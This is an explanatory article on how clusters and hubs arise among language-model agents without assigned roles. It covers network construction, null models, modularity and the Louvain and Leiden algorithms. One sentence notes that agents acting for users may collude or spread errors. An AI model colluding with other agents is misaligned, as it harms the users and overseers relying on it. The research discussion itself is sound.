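# How sub-communities and central members form among language-model agents without assigned roles

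## Agent societies and the networks drawn from their messages

An agent society is a population of software agents, each running on a large language model, that interact repeatedly in a shared environment such as a group chat, a forum or a simulated town. Researchers build such societies to imitate human groups or to have agents work on a problem as a team. Another example is Moltbook, a public forum launched in January 2026 that is meant for agents' accounts and that people can watch. When agents can contact one another freely, some pairs and clusters keep talking, and a few agents draw far more attention than the others. A cluster is a sub-community if its members have more ties to one another than chance would produce, and an agent in a prominent position is a central member.

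Sub-communities and central members can form among language-model agents even when no designer has told any agent to lead, pass messages on or belong to a group. Interaction among the agents may produce this structure, but it may also come from the model, the prompts or the platform, which are in place before the first message is sent. It is often hard to tell which of these is responsible. The structure a researcher finds also depends, more than one might expect, on how the messages are turned into a network.

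### What an agent consists of

On its own, a language model takes in text, returns text and retains nothing between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is the code that assembles the prompt, carries out whatever action the model's reply calls for and feeds back the result, repeatedly and without human intervention. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that behaviour such as negotiation or deception appears once the model is part of a system with memory, planning and tools, and rarely comes from the model alone.

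*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a society of fifty agents. Each agent has instructions for using its tools, a persona and a memory. The persona is a fixed description of a character, taken from a public bank of synthetic people. The memory starts empty and the agent writes it for itself, so an event is recorded there only if the model writes a note about it. All fifty agents run on the same model, so at the outset they differ only in their personas. Their tools give them access to three platforms: a public feed, private messages and group workspaces.

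An agent stays idle until a notification arrives or thirty minutes pass without activity. The harness then wakes it, and it checks its notification queue. It may then read, reply, post, write to memory, check the queue again or stop. Suppose agent A sends B a private message, which enters B's queue. When B wakes, the model receives the notification along with B's instructions, persona and memory. It answers A and may add a note about the exchange to B's memory. The prompt includes that note the next time B wakes. B then has a record of A but not of the other forty-eight agents, and this small difference can start a lasting tie between A and B.

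Memory can be more elaborate. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, gave each agent a time-stamped record of everything it perceived and did, which soon grew too long to fit into a prompt. Their code therefore ranks the entries before each decision:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the agent last retrieved the entry. The model rates importance from 1 to 10, low for brushing teeth and high for a breakup. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation. The code rescales each score to between 0 and 1, adds the three together, and puts the top entries into the prompt until the space runs out. The agents also produce "reflections", general conclusions drawn from recent entries, two or three times a simulated day, and these go into the same record.

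This sounds like plumbing, but it affects who seeks out whom. Park and colleagues give the case of Klaus, a student, whom a user asks to name one acquaintance to spend an hour with. Working from plain observations, the agent names Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour it has run into most often. With reflections added, it names Maria, who shares its interest in research. (Words like "choose" and "remember" are shorthand throughout this field. Park and colleagues say of their own usage that it implies no human-like agency.)

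### From a message log to a network

A society like this leaves a log of who sent what to whom, and when. A researcher turns the log into an interaction network by drawing each agent as a node and joining two nodes with a tie if the log records contact between them. In an invented example, seven agents, A to G, write to each other over two days.

| Pair | Messages one way | Messages the other way | When |
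|---|---|---|---|
| AB | A to B: 5 | B to A: 4 | both days |
| AC | A to C: 3 | C to A: 3 | both days |
| BC | B to C: 4 | C to B: 2 | both days |
| CD | C to D: 0 | D to C: 2 | Monday only |
| DE | D to E: 1 | E to D: 1 | Tuesday only |
| EF | E to F: 3 | F to E: 4 | both days |
| EG | E to G: 0 | G to E: 5 | both days |
| FG | F to G: 2 | G to F: 2 | both days |

If any message counts as contact, the network has eight ties: AB, AC, BC, CD, DE, EF, EG and FG. They form two triangles, ABC and EFG, joined through D. An agent's degree is the number of ties it has. C and E have degree 3, and the other agents have degree 2. Every path between the triangles runs through D, even though its degree is no higher than that of most other agents. Betweenness is a measure of this kind of position. Modularity measures how strongly a network divides into clumps like these two triangles.

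All of this depends on the rule for what counts as a tie, because the same messages produce different networks under different rules. If a tie requires at least three messages between two agents, CD and DE disappear, which isolates D and disconnects the triangles ABC and EFG. If a tie instead requires that each agent has written to the other, CD and EG disappear, which separates ABC from the rest and leaves the other agents in a chain, D–E–F–G.

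Studies differ considerably in what they count as a tie. Alisch and colleagues count two agents as in contact during a given hour if one messages the other, mentions it in a public post, or reads something it wrote, so an agent that only reads still gets ties. The choice of rule also affects how densely connected Moltbook appears. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, drew two networks from the same twelve days of activity on the site. In the first, a tie joins two agents that posted in the same topic forum, or "submolt". This gives about 32 million ties among 10,191 agents, about 60 per cent of all possible pairs, mostly because so many agents posted in one general forum. In the second, a tie joins two agents if one commented on the other's post, which gives 108,512 connected pairs among 14,067 agents, about one possible pair in a thousand.

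Posting in the same huge forum is weak evidence that two agents have any relationship, though I would not call the first network outright wrong.

 

Price and colleagues correct for forum size by weighting the ties. If *k* agents have posted in a forum, it adds 1/(*k* − 1) to the tie between any two of them. A forum with five posters therefore adds 0.25 to each tie, while one with 5,000 adds about 0.0002.

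A tie's weight is more often a plain count of messages, and it can change which agents look important. An agent's strength is the sum of the weights of its ties. In the example, C and E have the highest degree, but A and B have greater strength, at 15 each against 14 each for C and E. Direction also matters. E receives messages from three agents (D, F and G) and writes to two. G sends E five messages and gets no answer, but a network without directions shows EG as a tie like any other.

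On a forum, researchers must decide which agent a tie points to, because a comment can address the post's author or another commenter. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), a reply to a comment points to that comment's author, and any other comment points to the post's author. A tie's weight is the number of comments one agent directs at the other in this way. Price and colleagues could collect only comments made directly on a post, and at most 100 per post. Their network therefore has no ties from deeper replies and loses the most ties around the busiest posts, whose authors are the most likely to be central.

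The network also depends on the time window. Monday's messages connect D only to the left-hand triangle and Tuesday's only to the right-hand one, so D appears as a bridge only when the two days are combined. Even then, no news could have passed through D from one triangle to the other. C never wrote to D, so nothing could pass from left to right, and D sent its last message to C before hearing from E on Tuesday, so nothing could pass from right to left.

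The best evidence on time windows comes from data on people. In *Effects of time window size and placement*, Krings, Karsai and colleagues (2012) built networks from six months of calls among 2.1 million customers of a Belgian mobile operator, using longer and longer windows. A window of about 30 days captured 90 per cent of the customers, but capturing 90 per cent of the ties required 149 days. Short windows favoured strong ties inside dense groups, and the tendency of ties to form triangles peaked at around nine days. Longer windows added more and more weak or chance contacts. Networks from consecutive windows were most alike when each window lasted about 30 days, but Krings and colleagues conclude that no window length gives the one true network.

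A month-long window may not suit agents that wake every half hour. Alisch and colleagues use hourly windows, while *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) divides Moltbook's comments and replies into daily networks. An agent that is central for one busy afternoon could stand out in a daily network but go unnoticed in a monthly one.

### The town of 25 agents

In the best-known early attempt to measure ties in an agent society, Park and colleagues built a town called Smallville in 2023, with houses, a café, a college and shops. Its 25 agents ran on the model then behind ChatGPT. They moved around the town for two simulated days and talked when they met.

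To measure acquaintance, the researchers asked each agent at the start and again at the end whether it knew of each of the others. A pair had a tie if both said yes. The researchers also checked the positive answers against the agents' memories, and found that 6 of 453 answers were invented. They then computed the network's density, the share of possible ties that exist:

density = 2 × ties / (agents × (agents − 1))

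The network density of the seven-agent example is 16/42, or 0.38. In Smallville, density rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Its 25 agents form 300 possible pairs, so the number of acquainted pairs rose from about 50 to about 222, and the number of others the average agent knew rose from four to almost eighteen.

The agents made many new acquaintances in two days, and nobody scripted the meetings. However, this gives little information about sub-communities or central members. An agent can keep "knowing of" another without speaking to it again, so these ties mostly accumulate and the network tends to fill up. The network also does not distinguish a close pair from two agents that once exchanged greetings in the park.

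The researchers also wrote much of the characters' social life in advance. A paragraph about John Lin, the pharmacist, named his wife and son, the neighbours he knew well, the neighbours he had only heard of, and a colleague with whom he liked to discuss politics. Isabella, whose Valentine's Day party became the study's most famous episode, worked in the café where other agents came to eat, and the researchers had given her the idea of the party. If she turned out to be a hub of the town, one run with one cast could not show whether her interactions or her job made her one. The decision to start a conversation also went through a procedure in the code, which *Infected Smallville* (2025) altered when it reused the town with a newer model.

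A single run also cannot show whether the same agents would meet, or the same pairs grow close, if the simulation were run again. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that in an open-ended simulation, a small variation in one agent may change how the whole society develops. Testing whether ties recur requires repeated runs from the same starting state and a calculation of how often a tie would recur by chance. Repeated runs were difficult in 2023, when simulating two days cost thousands of dollars and took several days to compute.

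*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a later reconstruction, suggests how much the spread of the party invitation could depend on the network. The town's actual relationship graph was not available, so the reconstruction used an assumed one. With about four acquaintances per agent, the news reached about 7 of the 25 agents, and with ten it reached about 19. In the original simulation, it reached 13.

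### Where the evidence now comes from

Studies since then fall into four settings, and the agents' freedom differs a great deal from one to the next.

In the most restricted setup, agents choose partners from a list. The review *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which each agent in an imaginary social network sees all the users and how many friends each one has, then decides whom to link to. The experimenter decides who is on the list and what it shows about them, and the agents need not exchange any messages.

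In free conversation, agents decide whether to make contact, with whom, through which channel and what to note down afterwards. The society of Alisch and colleagues is an example. Its agents have no task and no list of candidates, though the researchers still chose the personas, the model and the platforms.

*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) names Chirper and Moltbook as agent-only social platforms. Such platforms are live services that researchers observe from outside. On Moltbook, an agent can choose a forum, write posts, comment on other agents' posts and vote. People set the agents up and may prompt them, so it is uncertain how much of this activity is the agents' own, and Price and colleagues warn that public traces are not enough to tell. Early on, checks on whether an account belonged to an agent were weak or absent.

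When a group of agents is given a shared task, the open question is how they divide the work. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), for instance, identical agents hold different facts relevant to the same problem. Depending on the experiment, they can give their budget to another agent or write their own prompts, and no one tells them which agent should collect the facts.

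## What counts as unassigned, and what counts as emergent

Researchers always shape an agent society to some degree, and van Duijn and colleagues describe this control as a spectrum. At one end, researchers give every agent a role and a protocol for interacting. At the other, they put agents into an open environment and see what structure forms, though their design choices still "seed the outcomes".

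"No assigned roles" is only informative alongside a list of what the designers did fix. Seven things matter for the shape of a network.

| What designers may fix | Example | Does it reserve a position for an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Job | One agent must collect the facts | Yes |
| Rank | One agent approves the others' work | Yes |
| Speaking order | One agent always goes first | Yes, the position of first speaker |
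| Persona | One agent is a talkative shopkeeper | Only if the persona puts it in the others' path |
| Underlying model | Some agents run on a stronger model | No, but it may tilt the outcome |
| Name | The agents differ in name | No, but it may tilt the outcome |
| Who is shown to whom | A feed puts some posts at the top | Only if the designers choose which agents benefit |

A position in the network is unassigned if the designers wrote no instruction or rule that reserves it for a particular agent. An agent can still become central in an unassigned position because of its name or its model, with little influence from the interaction, so "unassigned" and "emergent" need separate tests.

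### Hard cases

If agents are identical except for their names, any hub among them is unassigned, but it isn't necessarily emergent. *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia, 2023) found that the model it tested was biased toward some names, which was enough to make certain agents popular. Such a hub comes from the model's training and would appear even if the agents never communicated.

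Agents with personas but no jobs are harder to classify, because a persona usually includes an occupation. An occupation in a biography doesn't give an agent a job in the group. For example, a "quantum computing engineer" has no special duty in a number-guessing game. Isabella's café job in Smallville is closer to an assigned role, because it brought her into contact with the other agents. According to *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social simulations, whether a persona counts as an assignment depends on the research question. Making most agents selfish would spoil a general study of how agents share a common fund, but it is fine in a study of how selfish agents share one.

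*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose their own jobs but spoke in a fixed order, so only the jobs were unassigned. If the first speaker is central, the fixed order is the likely cause.

A feed that ranks posts by popularity does not assign any agent a central role in advance. Early votes decide which agent becomes the hub, so the hub's identity may well come from the interaction, but its existence may owe more to the ranking rule. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, define emergence strictly, as coordinated behaviour that purely local interactions produce across a population without any central institution. Researchers often also use the word for set-ups where some mechanism collects and reports the state of the whole population. A popularity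 ranking is one such mechanism, so by the strict definition, a set-up that uses it cannot show that local incentives were enough to produce a hub.

### Four premises

Anyone who calls a sub-community or a hub emergent is making four claims:

1. Nobody assigned the positions.
2. The pattern exceeds chance.
3. The pattern depends on the interaction and not only on the agents' fixed traits.
4. The pattern lasts.

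Researchers can assign positions to agents without noticing. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because someone designed or trained them to produce the behaviour. Nobody trains a language model to make agent 17 a hub, but a prompt can come close to assigning it that role. *The PIMMUR Principles* covers 576 studies from 350 papers. Six language models judged the studies' instructions and flagged 50.6 per cent of them as steering the agents more than necessary. This figure is uncertain because the models agreed only moderately with human judges and tended to flag ordinary personality descriptions too. Studies of network formation did better than most, with about a third flagged.

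Agents may also recognise a textbook theory in the experiment and act it out. From the instructions alone, the six models correctly identified what a study was about in 65.2 per cent of cases. One of the audited experiments concerned social balance, the theory that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". The resulting states were balanced in 60.7 per cent of cases when the prompt listed who was friends with whom, but in 34.4 per cent when the agents had to work this out from conversation.

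Researchers can answer this objection by removing the suspect wording and rerunning the experiment, and some patterns survive. When the auditors redid De Marzo and colleagues' experiment with conversations in place of displayed friend counts, a few agents still ended up with far more ties than the rest. The problem is worse on a live platform, where nobody can rerun events. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), anyone with an access key could post on Moltbook in the name of any registered agent, so a hub on that site could be the work of a person.

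Whether a pattern exceeds chance depends on how chance is defined. Suppose fifty agents form lasting ties in ten runs, and each of the 1,225 possible pairs has a 5 per cent chance of a tie in any one run. About one pair should then form a tie in four or more runs by luck alone. Now suppose ten of the agents are far more sociable, so that the chance of a tie in any one run is 40 per cent for two sociable agents, 7.5 per cent for a sociable and a quiet agent, and 1.4 per cent for two quiet agents. The total number of ties hardly changes, but about thirty pairs should now form a tie in four or more runs, even though no agent prefers any particular partner.

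Those thirty pairs would look like strong evidence of special relationships when compared with a null model that ignores sociability, but not when compared with one that keeps each agent's number of ties. Alisch and colleagues compared their repeated runs with both kinds of null model.

Biologists have the same problem with animal groups. Farine (2017), in *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis*, notes that different null models often test different hypotheses. Farine and Carter (2021), in *Permutation tests for hypothesis testing with animal social network data*, compare two common methods. Shuffling the raw observations can remove the effects of time and place, but it assumes that the social structure is otherwise random. Shuffling the names on the finished network allows for real structure, but fails if time and place helped to shape the network. Timing affects agent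 networks too, because two agents that happen to wake at the same minute will answer each other faster, and shuffling names on the finished network does not correct for this.

One objection to the third claim, that the pattern depends on the interaction, is that the outcome was already in the model's training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised it in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, in response to an experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues. Random pairs of agents each picked a word from a list and earned a reward if the words matched, and whole populations ended up using the same word. Barrie and Törnberg argued that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its outcome.

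Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that the words were interchangeable, so recognising the game does not reveal which word will win. When they questioned the models, the models always assumed a single opponent and called it optimal to repeat a word that had worked. If the agents had rigidly followed that strategy, different pairs would have settled on different words and the population would never have agreed. Small committed minorities also overturned established words, which should not happen if the agents were following a script. Populations leaned towards certain words even when agents tested alone showed no preference.

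This explains well which word wins, but it explains less fully why populations converge at all. The leaning also differed between models, so the model clearly contributes something. The same distinction applies to networks. A model may well learn from its training data that groups have leaders, but it can't learn from that data that agent 17 is the leader, unless agent 17's name or persona suggests it.

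A natural way to test whether an agent's popularity comes from its name or its history is to swap the names or memories of two agents and see whether popularity follows what was swapped. Alisch and colleagues swapped both personas and memories and found that each changed an agent's behaviour, though they mainly measured this with personality tests, not the agent's place in the network. Memories also don't reflect history alone, because an agent's persona affects what it writes down.

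A single snapshot can't show whether a pattern lasts, because some agents will be ahead of the others in any snapshot of a busy network. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that influence on Moltbook concentrated only for short periods and that no agent kept a dominant position. To test persistence, a researcher has to follow the network through successive time windows and decide beforehand how long the pattern must last. The researcher also has to specify whether the test is for a lasting pattern or for an individual agent's lasting status, since a network may always have a hub while the agent in that position keeps changing.

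### Reliable ties and ties with a history

Two of these tests can conflict. Suppose a researcher runs the same society ten times and agent 17 becomes the hub every time. The result is very reliable, but the conversations can't have made much difference to who became the hub, since they went differently in each run. If a different agent becomes the hub each time, history matters a great deal, but no one could have predicted which agent it would be. If only one run produces a hub, it may have been a fluke.

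Researchers have cited opposite findings in support of emergence. Alisch and colleagues argue that if the same pairs form repeatedly, the structure is a property of the population and not of one particular run. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that their populations did not always settle on the same word, and take this as a sign that the result was not simply stored in the model.

Both can be right, because reliability and dependence on history are different properties, and a structure may have some of each. In Alisch and colleagues' society, for example, certain pairs recurred more often than the agents' sociability would explain, but most of the outcome still varied from run to run. Even a tie that recurs may not come from the traits of either agent alone. Two personas may suit each other in a way that shows only when they talk. Such a tie needs the interaction, but it would form under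 almost any history in which the two agents met.

### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for structure beyond the individual agents without using a network. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They cannot talk or see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many agents there are.

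Agents do badly in this game if they all act alike. If the target is 153 and all ten guess 15, the sum is 150. If all ten move up to 16, it is 160. Identical agents can alternate between these two sums forever. To hit the target, they need to guess differently, for instance with seven guessing 15 and three guessing 16.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the game instructions. In the second, each agent also had a persona. In the third, agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

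The analysis rests on mutual information, written *I*(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Sometimes two sources are informative only in combination. If two people each toss a coin, neither coin alone tells you whether the two match, but both together settle it. This is synergy. For two agents *i* and *j*, Riedl splits the information that their current guesses carry about their next guesses into four parts:

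information = unique to *i* + unique to *j* + redundant + synergy

Redundant information is what either agent would provide on its own. A further test concerns the group's total error, V, meaning the sum of the guesses minus the target:

S = *I*(V now; V next) − the sum over all agents of *I*(agent's guess now; V next)

If S is above zero, the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do. S can be negative when agents duplicate one another, even if some synergy exists.

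Small samples can produce positive values by chance, so Riedl compares the results with shuffled data. One shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round, so no agent keeps a stable identity. Another reorders blocks of rounds, which disrupts how agents adjust to one another over time.

Pooled over all groups, S was above zero in every condition. But this evidence is weaker than the tiny pooled p-values suggest, because only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected from chance alone. More groups, about 32 per cent, passed the pairwise synergy test. The pass rate on that test was lowest, at 18 per cent, among groups told to think about the others, compared with 37 per cent for groups given plain instructions and 44 per cent for those given personas.

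Riedl also checked how well the guesses of any three agents predicted the group's next error. They clearly did better than shuffled data in the groups told to think about the others, but not in the groups given plain instructions or personas alone. Personas made the agents differ more consistently from one another, and the instruction to think about the others increased this further. But adding a third agent to the best pair gave no extra information, so the coordination was mostly pairwise.

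The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often they solved the game. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better. Three other capable models gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept oscillating. The findings also depend on the method of analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two and compared the groups with agents that mechanically halve the range, only the groups told to think about the others still showed synergy. With a simpler correction for trends over time, the other two conditions showed synergy and those groups did not.

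By the definition above, who guesses high and who guesses low in this game is unassigned. But Riedl told the agents that others might be playing such roles and that they should adapt to them. Much of the division of labour therefore comes from the prompt, and the agents settled only who does what. The game can show that a group is more than a collection of separate agents, but it cannot show sub-communities or hubs, because the agents exchange no messages, have no ties, and affect one another only through the group's feedback.

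### Agents with nothing at stake

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that even a structure that passes all four tests is of little value to social science, because emergence is easy to produce. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to four rules, and moving shapes appear although nothing in the game has a goal. They accept that populations of language models also produce emergent structure, including self-organising communities.

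In their view, these populations have nothing at stake. Social scientists study cooperation, cheating and the enforcement of norms, which exist only where someone could do better by acting against the group. A language model learned to predict text, and a predictor bears none of the consequences of what it predicts. It can describe a betrayal without having anything to gain or lose from one. Thomas Schelling's simulated agents of 1971 did have interests, though they were cruder than language models.

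Downes and colleagues tested part of this with 540 agents from three model families. Groups of four drew supplies from a shared stock over eight periods. In one condition, the payoffs were only described. In another, each agent had a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 units per period, and was permanently eliminated if its reserve reached zero. To survive, an agent had to draw at least 13.75 units per period on average.

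Afterwards the agents stated how much they would take depending on how much the others took. When others took little, the Llama agents with a reserve to protect said they would take about 12 units less than those without one, and the Amazon Nova agents about 9 less. The Claude agents gave much the same answers with or without a reserve. No agent stated a free rider's strategy of always taking the maximum, whereas about 30 per cent of people do the equivalent in a related game. Between 22 and 32 per cent of the agents with a reserve ran out of it, many because they took too little.

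The experiment has a serious flaw, which Downes and colleagues admit. Every agent received whatever it asked for, however little was left in the stock, so no agent could harm another and there was nothing to free-ride on. The absence of free riders is therefore unsurprising. The agents also had no personas, so their uniformity may only reflect the model's tendency to give its most typical answer. For now, the experiment gives the argument about stakes little support.

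This objection doesn't apply to much of the subject. Downes and colleagues themselves say that agents without interests can reproduce conventions, the spread of information and shifts of opinion, because these need only transmission and local adjustment. Clusters and hubs in a message network can form in the same way. The objection does apply when someone calls a cluster an alliance or a hub a leader, since those words imply that the agents have something to gain.

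### Societies in their own right

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, start from a different place. Agents increasingly deal with one another on behalf of their users, and when they collude or spread errors the effects are real whether or not people would have behaved that way. Agent societies therefore deserve study for their own sake, and not only as stand-ins for human ones. Lee and colleagues set four conditions for a valid society:

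- **Individualised objectives.** Each agent can pursue its own goal, or its user's, even against the others. A planner, a coder and a reviewer working on one program do not qualify, because they all serve the same end.
- **Rules and governance.** The agents share rules about what they may do and what happens if they break them. Agents that merely run into one another across the open internet have no such rules.
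- **Autonomy.** The agents make the decisions themselves. Trading programs that execute fixed strategies form, at most, a society of the firms that own them.
- **Scale and complexity.** A large population interacts over a long time. Two or three haggling agents are too few, and a chatbot that serves billions of people separately has the numbers but no lasting relationships.

By this standard, no valid agent society exists yet. Smallville was too small, and its agents shared cooperative goals. Moltbook is large enough, but the doubts about its agents' autonomy remain, and its public records do not show whether the agents have stable goals.

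Like Lee and colleagues, Downes and colleagues want agents that have something of their own to pursue, but the two groups differ on what would supply it. Lee and colleagues hold that a goal given by a user can be enough. Downes and colleagues doubt that a goal written into a prompt amounts to a stake, and suspect that agents may need training in which their choices have lasting consequences.

None of the four conditions is necessary for a hub or a sub-community to form, so researchers shouldn't wait for a valid society before studying them. But the condition on objectives limits how far the present results generalize, because most of the closest observations of free conversation come from agents with no goals. Alisch and colleagues expect that agents with a shared task or competition for scarce resources would have more partners than the agents they observed.

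## Sub-communities: what they are and how they are detected

A sub-community is a set of agents with more ties among themselves than a stated chance model predicts. Network scientists have not agreed on a more exact definition. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, call the search for communities an ill-defined problem, with no standard definition and no standard way to validate a method. Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues (2017), in *Different approaches to community detection*, recommend choosing a method that suits the study's purpose.

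The purpose of detecting sub-communities in an agent society is usually to find groups of agents that interact mainly with one another. Several other patterns are easy to mistake for these groups.

Two agents may form a lasting pair, writing to each other every day for a month, even if neither has anything to do with the other's contacts. A sub-community, by contrast, may form and dissolve within an afternoon.

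A topic forum groups agents by subject, but they may post there without ever addressing one another. Price and colleagues built a network of Moltbook accounts based on shared forums. In it, 14 accounts promoting the cryptocurrency Nano formed a cluster in which nearly every pair was linked, though they may never have talked to each other.

Agents that share a trait may or may not form a group, and both outcomes occur among people. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, divided 2.6 million customers of a Belgian mobile operator into groups using only their calls. In 35 of the 36 groups with more than 10,000 members, over 85 per cent of members spoke the same language. More than 60 per cent of the German speakers were in a single group, but English speakers were spread fairly evenly across all the groups and so did not form a community.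 Agents whose personas share an occupation could also fail to form one. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016) treats the relationship between recorded traits and network groups as something to test.

Similar texts are even weaker evidence of a sub-community. Two agents can write about consciousness in nearly the same words without having read each other's posts, especially if they run on the same model. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorted the titles of Moltbook posts into 150 topics by similarity of meaning and analysed the network of comments separately.

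### The modularity score

The usual way to score a division of a network into groups is modularity, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as

Q = the sum over all groups of [ *l*/L − (*d*/2L)² ]

Here L is the number of ties in the whole network, *l* is the number inside the group, and *d* is the sum of its members' degrees. The first term is the share of all ties that fall inside the group, and the second is the share expected there by chance. Every tie has two ends, so the network has 2L ends, of which the group's members hold *d*. If someone cut all the ties and rejoined the ends at random, the probability that a given tie had both ends in the group would be about (*d*/2L)². A group whose members have many ties therefore needs more internal ties to score well.

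The seven-agent network from earlier has eight ties: AB, AC, BC, CD, DE, EF, EG and FG. Suppose a researcher splits it into two groups, {A, B, C, D} and {E, F, G}. Only the tie DE connects the groups. The first group has four internal ties and a total degree of 9, and the second has three internal ties and a total degree of 7.

Q = 4/8 − (9/16)² + 3/8 − (7/16)² ≈ 0.37

Other divisions of the same network score as follows.

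| Division | Q |
|---|---|
| All seven agents together | 0 |
| ABCD and EFG | 0.37 |
| ABC and DEFG | 0.37 |
| ABC, D alone, and EFG | 0.35 |
| Every agent alone | −0.15 |

Two divisions tie for the highest score, 0.37, so the network has no unique best division. D fits equally well in either group. A study that reported only one of these divisions would give the false impression that D clearly belongs to one group.

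If the ties carry weights, the formula uses sums of weights in place of counts. With the message counts of the example, putting D with A, B and C gives 0.437 and putting it with E, F and G gives 0.449, so the two divisions no longer score the same. D exchanged exactly two messages with each side, and the second division scores higher only because E, F and G exchanged fewer messages overall than A, B and C. Adding D to the smaller total makes the two groups more equal in weight, which lowers the share expected by chance.

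The number of groups also limits Q. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) shows that Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/*k* with *k* groups. Two groups can therefore score at most 0.5, while fifty agents that talk only in 25 separate pairs score 0.96. A higher Q does not mean more community life, since the agents in pairs have no group larger than two.

### How Louvain searches and what Leiden repairs

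Seven agents can be divided into groups in 877 ways, which a computer can check instantly. Fifty agents can be divided in roughly 10 to the power of 47 ways, which is too many to check, so researchers use shortcuts. The most popular is the Louvain algorithm of Blondel and colleagues.

Louvain starts with every agent in a group of its own. It then goes through the agents one at a time and computes how much Q would rise if the agent joined each neighbouring group:

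gain = *t*/L − *k* × *d*/(2L²)

In this formula, *t* is the number of ties from the agent to the group, *k* is the agent's degree and *d* is the group's total degree. The agent moves to the group that raises the score most, or stays where it is if no move raises the score. The algorithm cycles through the agents until no single move raises the score.

In the seven-agent network, the agents take turns in alphabetical order. A can join B for a gain of 0.094 or C for a gain of 0.078. It joins B, which has fewer ties than C, making a tie to B more surprising. C then joins A and B, D joins E, and F joins G. In the second round, E gains more by joining F and G, so it leaves D. D is now alone and can gain 0.016 by joining either triangle, so a tie-breaking rule in the software determines where it goes.

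In its second phase, Louvain collapses each group into a single node and repeats the procedure on the smaller network. In this example, the smaller network has two nodes, and merging them would bring Q back to 0, so the algorithm stops. Larger networks take several passes. On a well-known network of 34 karate club members, Blondel and colleagues got six groups after the first pass and four after the second, and the third pass changed nothing.

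The result depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the agents. Early tests by Blondel and colleagues suggested that the order has little effect on Q, but D shows that the membership can change while Q stays the same.

Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found a more serious defect, which is that Louvain can produce groups that are internally disconnected. Suppose one agent is the only link between two halves of a group, and it moves to another group where it has more contacts. The two halves now have no tie between them, but they may stay in the same group because Louvain only considers moving one agent at a time, and each remaining agent may still be best placed where it is. Once Louvain collapses the group into a single node, it can no longer separate the halves. In tests on six large networks, up to 16 per cent of Louvain's groups were disconnected,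 and up to 25 per cent were badly connected. Running Louvain again from its own result raised Q but increased the number of disconnected groups.

The Leiden algorithm, by Traag and colleagues, fixes this by adding a step before the collapse. It splits each group into single agents, then merges them again only within the group and only where they are well enough connected. It then collapses these smaller groups, which can later move independently. Traag and colleagues proved that Leiden's groups are always connected. On the six networks they tested, Leiden also found higher scores and ran faster than Louvain, so there is little reason to prefer Louvain now. The fix is important for studying agent societies because a Louvain community may contain two sets of agents that never exchanged a message with each other.

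Leiden usually maximises the same score, though, and the remaining problems lie in the score itself.

### Why a positive score proves little

Maximising Q means picking the best of an enormous number of divisions, so the chosen division will look good even in a network with no groups. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, demonstrated this with networks in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a tie. In a network of 200 nodes with a 2 per cent chance of a tie between each pair, a random division into seven groups puts about eight ties inside each group. The best division into seven puts about 36 inside each, giving a Q of roughly 0.49. Fortunato and Barthélemy mention a rule of thumb that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 is a clear sign of real groups, but this network exceeds that threshold without having any.

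This accidental score is higher in sparser networks. McDiarmid and Skerman report that in large random networks with more than about one tie per node, the highest Q is inversely proportional to the square root of the average degree, and that with fewer ties it approaches 1. Two agent societies with different amounts of traffic will therefore differ in Q even if the agents in both choose their contacts at random.

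Some tests use a baseline that is too low. Papachristou and Yuan (2025), in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, had fifty agents choose up to five contacts each from descriptions of the others' location, hobby and favourite colour. They ran Louvain on the resulting networks, found Q significantly above zero, and took this as evidence of community structure. But random networks of that size and density reach a Q of roughly 0.25 by Guimerà and colleagues' formula. Papachristou and Yuan also weighted each tie by the number of traits the two agents shared, which favours groups of similar agents even if the agents link at random. The agents may well have formed communities, since the experiment gives other evidence that they preferred similar partners, but the test against zero can't establish that they did.

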